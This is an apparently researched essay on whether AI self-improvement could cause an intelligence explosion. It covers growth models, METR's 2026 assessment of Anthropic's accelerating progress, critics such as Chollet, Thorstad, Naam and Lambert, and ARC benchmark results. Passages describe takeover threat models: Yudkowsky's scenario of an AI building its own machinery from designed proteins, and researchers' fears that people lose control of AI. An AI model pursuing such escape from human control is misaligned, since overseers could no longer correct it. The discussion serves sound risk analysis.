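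One reason is that developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Nobody can check so quickly whether a research direction was a good choice. Skill at checkable problems may still carry over to research, as the AI-written proofs of long-open theorems might suggest, since finding them took more than routine calculation. But a mathematician can use a proof checker to confirm that a proof is correct, while the agents in the NeurIPS study had no similar way to confirm that they had answered a research question. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in November 2026 that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were "a couple of months away". For that to come true, models would very soon have to acquire the judgement that METR's staff and the NeurIPS researchers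 found missing.

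## Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down

If a future model acquired the judgement that today's agents lack and took over all of an AI company's research, it could design its successor, which could design the next model, and so on. Good expected this loop to produce an explosion, but it could also run at a constant pace or gradually slow down. Chollet argued in his 2017 essay that real self-improving systems follow one of these two slower patterns.

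### Robots, empires and investments

Chollet pointed out that self-improving systems already surround us. Better factory robots make better factory robots, a larger empire can afford more soldiers to enlarge it further, and an investor can reinvest the profits. He considered science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. In passages that MIRI quotes, he denied that any complex system in the real world follows the rule

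X(t + 1) = X(t) × a, with a greater than 1

which is the formula for exponential growth. He thought such systems usually show "linear or sigmoidal improvement". Sigmoidal growth follows an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off.

Chollet argued that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions slow self-improvement. When one part of a system improves, he argued, the other parts hold it back. As a science matures, newcomers need more training and each researcher masters a smaller piece of the field. Success also provokes resistance, as when neighbouring states unite against a growing empire. Chollet added that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and suggested that this might be why people with very high IQs are more prone to certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would prove that humans cannot be much smarter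 than chimpanzees. He would expect exceptionally clever chimpanzees to have more neurological disorders too, because biological systems tend to break down outside the conditions they evolved for.

Investing is a poor example for Chollet's argument. Someone who earns 7% a year and reinvests it all will double the money about every ten years, which is the rule he said no complex system follows. The growth has to stop eventually, if only because a large enough investor runs out of good investments, but the money can double many times first. Empires fit his argument better, because land is limited and neighbouring states resist expansion.

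### How fast science progresses

Chollet supported his claim that science advances linearly by citing his 2012 essay, "The Singularity is not coming". He judged that physics had made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, and that medicine had improved at a steady rate for decades on nearly every measure.

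Whether progress appears to speed up or slow down depends largely on how it is measured. To compare two half-centuries of physics, someone has to judge how important quantum mechanics is relative to the later theory of quarks. In 2018 Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen made such comparisons more systematically by repeatedly asking physicists to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries. The physicists did not rate recent decades above the early twentieth century. Medical measures have a different weakness. A survival rate cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off however fast medicine improves. The number of components on a chip, by contrast, grew exponentially over some of the same decades.

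Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single, unified agent to have the same trouble. This conceded a lot, and his explanation was speculative. Linear progress is also less encouraging than it sounds, because the number of scientists grew enormously over the same period. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

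The history of chips only partly supports Chollet's argument. Returns to research diminished severely, as he would predict, but contrary to his argument, transistor density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept adding researchers. A self-improving AI would similarly face harder problems with each generation but bring more research ability to them. Whether its progress sped up or slowed down would depend on whether its ability grew faster than the difficulty of the problems.

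### Economic growth and chain reactions

Yudkowsky thought "a single glance at world GDP" refuted Chollet's claim about exponential growth. World GDP grew by far less than 1% a year for most of recorded history, and by about 3% a year in recent decades. He inferred that every input the economy needed had either kept up with growth or stopped being needed. He argued that intelligent people deliberately look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the economy did not run out of wheat in 1200.

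This is a good answer to the claim that bottlenecks always stop exponential growth. It is weaker as evidence about intelligence, since economic output measures what people will pay for and grew partly because the population grew. Exponential growth is also not enough for an explosion. A post on Princeton's CITP blog gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes 70 years to double, so its owner never suddenly becomes rich.

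Yudkowsky argued that the speed of the loop also matters, and accused Chollet of ignoring it. Neutrons in a nuclear bomb release more neutrons, which makes the bomb a self-reinforcing system like science or investing, but its chain reaction finishes in about a millionth of a second. He expected a program that improves itself on fast transistors to progress much faster than a community of human scientists. He also argued that a limit does not make growth safe, just as a supernova's heat is finite but would still kill anyone in a fireproof suit.

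The comparison with a bomb holds only if every step of the self-improvement loop is fast, but training a new model is slow. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that escapes such limits by learning to design proteins and building its own machinery from them, after which it would need little from the human economy. This scenario assumes an AI already far more capable than the one that starts the loop.

### The condition for acceleration

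Economists who study innovation have a simple model that makes the disagreement exact. Let A be the capability of AI software, for example how much useful work a company can get from a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then

(dA/dt) ÷ A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of capability, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as capability rises.

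Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to capability. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate vary as

A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement raises the growth rate. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, growth slows down. We can express the same condition as whether the ratio r = λ ÷ β, the returns to research, is above, equal to or below 1. When research effort has been growing exponentially, r is the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

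Each doubling of capability takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| −1 | 2 | 512 years | 1,023 years |

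The bottom row shows linear growth, which Chollet thought typical. Growth is also linear in Bostrom's case where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The third row falls between linear growth and an explosion. The loop gradually slows, but capability still grows a thousandfold in 20 years. So if a critic shows that r is below 1, that rules out a runaway loop, but progress can still be fast.

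If the pattern in the top row continued, capability would become infinite before the end of the eighth year. That is physically impossible, so at some point the returns must fall or an input must run out. The model does not predict where this happens, and an acceleration that stopped after ten doublings would still worry most people who fear an explosion.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

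The philosopher David Thorstad developed the doubts about growth most fully in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. He argued against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, so that our future depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents. He counted Good, Bostrom, Stuart Russell and the philosopher David Chalmers among its defenders.

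Thorstad argued that such a striking prediction needs strong evidence, because sustained accelerating growth is rare. He gave four reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom's work on chips suggests. One component that fails to improve can hold back the whole system. Chips, energy and money are limited. And large increases in hardware have often produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, programs' ratings rose roughly in a straight line while their computing power grew exponentially.

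Thorstad found little in the defenders' arguments to outweigh this. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad's criticism is well founded, because in the growth model this means assuming that λ is at least as large as β, which is the point in dispute.

His positive case is less decisive. Diminishing returns alone do not prevent acceleration, since β is above zero in every row of the table. Acceleration depends on how steeply returns diminish compared with the growth in research effort, which a list of obstacles does not establish. The chess example also depends on the units. A lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

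### When chips are scarce

The model so far treats research effort as one thing, but AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

R = L^a × K^(1 − a)

Here L is labour, K is computing power and a is the weight of labour. If AI does all the labour but the company cannot get more chips, labour grows with capability while computing power stays fixed, so the growth rate varies as A^(aλ − β). Progress then accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1.

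*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, taken from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With these weights, r has to be above 1.8 for progress to speed up if the supply of chips stays fixed. If r were 1.5, progress would slow down with a fixed supply but speed up as long as the supply kept pace with the AI workforce.

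Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula allows enough labour to make up for any shortage of chips. In reality, a million researchers cannot read off the result of an experiment nobody has run. If research effort is instead

R = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K)

and both inputs start at 1, then with K fixed R can never rise above 2, however large L becomes. This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking and computing each taking half the time. The loop would speed up briefly and then lose momentum as the remaining problems got harder.

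More efficient software, however, lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, so capability relieves some of the shortage of computing power it creates. This helps less if researchers can test the most important ideas only at the full size of the newest models. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle whether labour can substitute for computing power, using data on the staff and computing budgets of leading AI companies. Their basic analysis suggested that it could do so fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter, they found it could hardly do so at all.

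### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r for a whole AI company. Researchers usually estimate it for one kind of software by comparing past gains in efficiency with the growth in research effort. In 2024 Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for several other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2.

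That range runs from a loop that soon fades to one that accelerates sharply. Holding computing power fixed and using Greenblatt's weights lowers the middle value to 0.66, well below 1.

The available data will not easily narrow the range of estimates for r. Companies increased their staff and computing power together, so it is hard to tell which caused the gains, and a count of researchers or papers is a crude measure of effort. Past estimates may also not apply in a future where AI systems do the research, since r can fall as the best ideas run out. The model also assumes that research effort rises exactly in proportion to capability. If a somewhat better AI system were a far more productive researcher, because it could finish projects that its predecessor always failed at, the feedback loop would be stronger than r alone suggests.

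### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made the most direct attempt so far to find out whether a leading AI company's progress is accelerating, and published the result on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. For eleven weeks, from August to late October, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time researchers at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

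The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's best scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
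| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate to anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Any index without natural units has this weakness. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which leaves less room for the best models to score above the rest.

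METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The data included models that Anthropic had never released. METR worked from Anthropic's records of these models and did not test them itself. Brinsa notes that METR dated each model from when most employees could use it, and that the newest models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump.

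Readers cannot check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate r. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is believable, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of a team that was not unanimous.

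The assessment also changed the picture Anthropic had given in its public risk report in August, where it said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the factor in the private version was just below two, with the caveat that it might be higher. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

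### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A faster pace is evidence of a self-improvement loop only if AI caused it. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest.

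Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. A model's overall capability depends on computing power as well as software. If each contributed half of earlier progress and computing power keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If software contributed more than half, the factor is somewhat smaller. Cotra used a range of two to three.

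Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in progress, a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore guessed that Anthropic's researchers are now working about ten times as fast.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is strikingly close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration. One researcher gave a believable explanation for a speedup, saying that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now they try many more.

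Other estimates of how much AI helps researchers are lower or measure something narrower. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that the researchers' output has more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code often doesn't meet that condition. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compares one model with another, so it is evidence that a better model helps researchers more, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up a whole project.

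Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. METR ruled out the computing power used for training as the cause, but researchers also need chips for experiments. If AI lets them test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more chips for those tests. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experimental computing power doubles software progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain, so AI's share would be 55% even if it supplied all the extra labour. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This matters for the self-improvement loop because extra chips cost money and take time to make, while a better model can be copied at once.

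In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 and still running, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) suggests a cause other than automated research for the doubling in Anthropic's speed of progress. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were then too weak to be the reason, and nobody suggested that they were. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, so it may simply have got the same benefit later. Each company has had one doubling, and the leading edge of the field is not moving four times as fast as it once did.

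This would help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since the earlier period already contains OpenAI's faster progress. It fits less well with METR's view that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but the evidence for that view is redacted. A late benefit from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's progress on a steeper but straight line, whereas a strengthening loop should bend the line upwards again.

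### Whether the acceleration will continue

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses METR's findings to examine three links in the self-improvement loop. A better model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. Davidson, who works at Forethought, now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of progress on the index produced a surprisingly large increase in labour. He changed his view of the second link less. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps, but this does not test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. He thinks the third link is a little stronger than he had assumed. Overall, he considers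 an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but still far from inevitable.

Progress could double in speed once whether r is above or below 1. If AI made every researcher ten times faster and then stopped improving, progress would jump, then slow down as the problems got harder. Cotra points out that help from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace, because the human workforce is not growing any faster than before. Steady progress at twice the old rate would therefore be a sign that AI improvements were helping to produce further improvements, though not a sign of an explosion.

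Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's results as a sign that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He stresses that METR found no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report the same finding but say that AI could not yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

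METR's estimate would look wrong if Anthropic's progress on new, harder benchmarks matched its old trend. METR's claim about the cause would be doubtful if competitors with equally good research agents did not speed up, or if Anthropic slowed down once it stopped adding staff and computing power for experiments.

### The case that the loop is too weak

Five weeks before METR's assessment, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself, let alone run away. If his measure of strength is read as r with a fixed supply of chips, r would now be 0.1 to 0.2, far below the historical estimates for software. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology. He attributes the current pace to exponentially growing resources and thinks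 companies may need better AI just to maintain that pace, because each step is harder than the last.

He also argued that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment is evidence against that, unless nostalgebraist is right about the cause. It is much weaker evidence against Naam's main estimate, since a loop can speed up progress without being able to sustain it. The decisive test would be a period in which a company's budget for chips and staff stopped growing. Naam would be wrong if software kept improving at the same rate, because the loop would then be sustaining itself, while those who expect an explosion would be wrong if progress soon faded. No leading company is likely to run this test on purpose. Naam asks for better data and says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

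Noah Smith, who published the essay, was undecided and doubted the answer would matter much in practice. He expected AI in 2040 to look godlike whether or not there was an intelligence explosion, which is roughly what the third row of the growth table implies.

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) gives a more practical account of why the self-improvement loop might weaken. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who specialises in the later stages of training, accepts that models are becoming central to their own development. But he argues that runaway improvement depends on three assumptions: models can keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger gain than the last, and no friction builds up along the way. He expects friction to make all three fail, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

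Lambert's main example is that agents can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at lowering a single measure of error, but that doesn't always make a model more useful to people. The best researchers make many separate improvements work together, and Lambert puts more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also borrows the "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence was that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is a weak measure of progress, because a trivial patent counts as much as one for the transistor.

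Lambert's prediction is hard to test until someone specifies which quantity should grow linearly. Scores on Epoch's index already rise nearly linearly for long stretches, even while the computing power behind them grows exponentially. On that index, a single change of slope followed by another straight line would fit his view, while repeated upward bends would count against it. An agent that could improve a model on many measures at once, without a person to balance them, would also count against it.

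### The warning of September 2026

The day after Naam's essay appeared, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a report in which more than 20 researchers treated an intelligence explosion as a practical problem for governments. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the signatories, who wrote in a personal capacity, included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

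They argued that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and cited the rising share of Anthropic's code and research that AI produces as evidence. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. A single company might then run an AI workforce equal to millions of the best human researchers. They expected earlier medical cures and other benefits, but feared that AI would advance faster than society could adapt, that people would lose control of it, and that the usual checks on power would fail.

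The paper is important partly because of who signed it. In 2017 a critic could describe belief in an explosion as an enthusiasm of people outside mainstream research, but that description no longer fits. Some signatories work for companies that profit when their products seem extraordinarily powerful, but Hinton and Bengio do not. Their standing is still no substitute for an estimate of r. The paper's forecast depends on the loop's output, and the share of work that AI does is only an input. Millions of AI systems doing research would also have to divide up problems much better than teams of agents have so far, and share a limited supply of chips.

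The warning concerns something that could happen, so a few more years without an intelligence explosion would not refute it. Its extrapolations are easier to check, and they will have failed if AI systems still cannot complete a research project of several months in late 2028. The argument as a whole would be much weaker if AI took over most of the research at the leading companies and their models improved no faster than before. The clearest evidence for it would be models improving at a rising pace at a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing.

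## Whether general-purpose language models refute the critics of general intelligence

The models that write most of Anthropic's code can also translate a contract or explain a tax rule, and nobody built a separate program for each job. This looks like a refutation of the critics who called general intelligence a myth. But that phrase covers at least four different claims, and each would take different evidence to refute:

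1. **No system can do well on all possible problems.** Only a mistake in the mathematics could refute this.
2. **AI will remain a collection of narrow tools.** One system that did many unrelated jobs well, without engineers having built in each ability, would refute this.
3. **Covering many tasks is not intelligence.** This is a point about meaning, so no experiment can refute it. But critics usually add that AI models have coverage and nothing more, and a model that quickly learned unfamiliar tasks would refute that.
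4. **No single mechanism produces broad ability.** To refute this, researchers would have to find one process inside a system that does most of the work across very different tasks.

Language models do not refute the critics' claim about all possible problems, which follows from the no free lunch theorem. The claim is correct, but it does little to weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion, which does not depend on denying it.

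### One training objective, many abilities

The claim that AI would stay narrow fitted the evidence in 2017, when every leading program did one job. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was the first famous counterexample. OpenAI trained it on one task, predicting the next token, over hundreds of billions of words. For each stretch of text, the network gave a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusted the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. No one labeled which passages were translation and which were arithmetic.

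Predicting text well takes many abilities. Knowing French makes it easier to continue "The French word for cheese is", and knowing how to add makes it easier to continue a worked sum. Tom Brown and his colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 by putting a few examples of a task in its input, with no further training. It could translate French into English, although about 93% of the words in its training data were English. It added two-digit numbers perfectly and got 80% of three-digit sums right. When the researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums, they found only 17, so GPT-3 cannot have remembered most of the answers. But it got only about 9% of five-digit sums right, so it had not learned the general procedure either.

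Developers train later models on conversations, mathematics and programming after training them to predict text, so GPT-3 is better evidence that abilities can appear without anyone training for each one. The later models are better evidence of how broad a single system can be. Together, GPT-3 and its successors refute the claim that AI will remain a collection of narrow tools.

### Transfer, or very wide training data

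Transfer, in which practice at one task improves performance at another, is evidence that a system has more than a separate stored skill for each kind of task. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google trained a language model to follow instructions on dozens of datasets, which they had grouped by type of task. They left out one type, such as translation, and tested the model on it. Without seeing any examples, the model outscored the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and training on more types of task improved its results on the types left out. But in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training worsened performance on those types.

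The missing type was absent only from this last stage of training. The web pages the model had learned from earlier contained plenty of translations, so Chollet's main objection to language models could still apply. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes such a model as a kind of database of millions of small text-processing programs, from which a prompt fetches one or a blend of several. In his view, if the training data are broad enough, nearly every request is close to something the model has stored, so it seems to solve new problems when it is only handling familiar ones.

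Chollet's example is the question of whether 10 kilos of steel weigh more than one kilo of feathers. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same. That is the right answer to the version common on the internet, which has one kilo of each.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 by having GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher. The model succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so a person working by hand would do about equally well on both.

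Chollet's objection explained a good deal about the models of that time. But it would be impossible to test if we took every success as proof that the training data contained something similar. A fair test needs problems that are new by a standard fixed in advance, and Chollet had designed ARC to provide such problems.

### How ARC works

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, cell by cell, in at most two attempts.

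A puzzle's first pair of grids might show a small blue square with a larger green one to its right, then only the green one. This fits both "keep the largest shape" and "keep the shape on the right". In the second pair, a long red bar remains and a short yellow bar to its right disappears, which rules out the rule about position. The final grid might contain three purple crosses of different sizes. A solver who has understood the rule will keep the largest cross, though no earlier grid contained a cross or anything purple.

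Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles assume only what children usually know by age four, such as how objects behave and how to count. Each puzzle follows a different rule, so remembering old solutions should not help. Two people who tried the original version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) points out that most puzzles in that version, now called ARC-AGI-1, need only one or two steps of reasoning, so a program can solve many of them by trying large numbers of rules. The designers left such puzzles out of ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles.

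ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the rules. The player gets a few keys and sometimes the ability to click on a cell, but no instructions. It has to find out by experiment what the controls do and even what counts as winning. Its score for each completed level is

(moves a strong human tester needed ÷ moves the AI needed)²

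up to a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that needs 20 moves where the human needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. In practice the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves, so a completed level normally earns at least about 4%. The leading models scored 0.5% or less at launch, which means that they rarely got past the opening levels.

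The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

The table gives the main results. Competition entries had to run on very limited computing power, which the companies' models did not.

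| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | about 5% | | |
| November 2024 | Competition winner | 53.5% | | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | | |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, released version | | 3% | |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | | 24% | |
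| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The 3% figure for o3 comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and most of the scores since July 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

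Chollet was largely right about the early models. GPT-4o was far more capable than GPT-3 at ordinary language tasks but solved only about one ARC puzzle in 20. ARC performance improved greatly when OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, which lets a model propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while its slower Deep Think system used 138,000.

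But o3 and its successors are still language models, and the textbook's claim that such a model is "helpless" without a direct equivalent in its training data no longer holds. Chollet and his colleagues now credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle new problems.

A high ARC score does not by itself prove that a system is general. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but has no use outside such puzzles. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that their small program, which has no neural network, solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. They describe ARC as a test for the bare minimum of fluid intelligence. Language models' ARC results mean more because the same models can also do thousands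 of other things.

### Notes, memory and the adapted setup

The large gap between the standard and adapted scores on ARC-AGI-3 has to do with memory. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the software also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records, as its own products do. With these changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

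ARC Prize now reports scores for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than in the standard setup at maximum effort. Many reports, including TNW's own, had misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one.

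TNW's headline goes too far, however. The memory settings contain no information about any game, so the model still has to discover the rules. People who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a moment before, so the adapted setup is the fairer comparison with them. The standard setup instead measures how well a model decides what to write down. Even in the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

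With its memory intact, Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually won. Astra wrote short notes on where each control was and the order in which to move a mechanism's parts. Once such a model had figured out how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

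### Cost and training for the test

The cost per puzzle has varied widely. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, for $2.20 a puzzle. That year's competition winner had scored 24% for $0.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq wrote a program that has a model repeatedly check and improve its answers. The program raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

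Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Human testers earned roughly $18 for each game they completed, including a bonus, so Astra cost about 19 times as much. That difference matters to anyone who wants to use such a system, but it matters less under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, because he measures efficiency by experience rather than money.

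That definition also takes into account what a system knows beforehand, so secret practice on similar puzzles would be a more serious problem. ARC's designers kept the test puzzles private, but a company can have a model invent similar ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Doing this millions of times would turn a test of learning back into a test of stored skill. Chollet and his colleagues think something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, deliberately or not. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. They could not determine how much this familiarity had raised its score.

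ARC-AGI-3 has better protection. Its private games are harder than the public ones and work differently, and the foundation tried to exclude systems built for the test. An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 showed how much such systems can affect scores. Without help, the model scored 0% on two public games. Software that researchers had designed around a few other games raised its score to 97.1% on one of the two but left it at 0% on the other.

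However, outsiders can't check whether a company trained its model on thousands of home-made games. The results are strong evidence that models can learn unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence about how unfamiliar those games were.

### What Chollet says the results show

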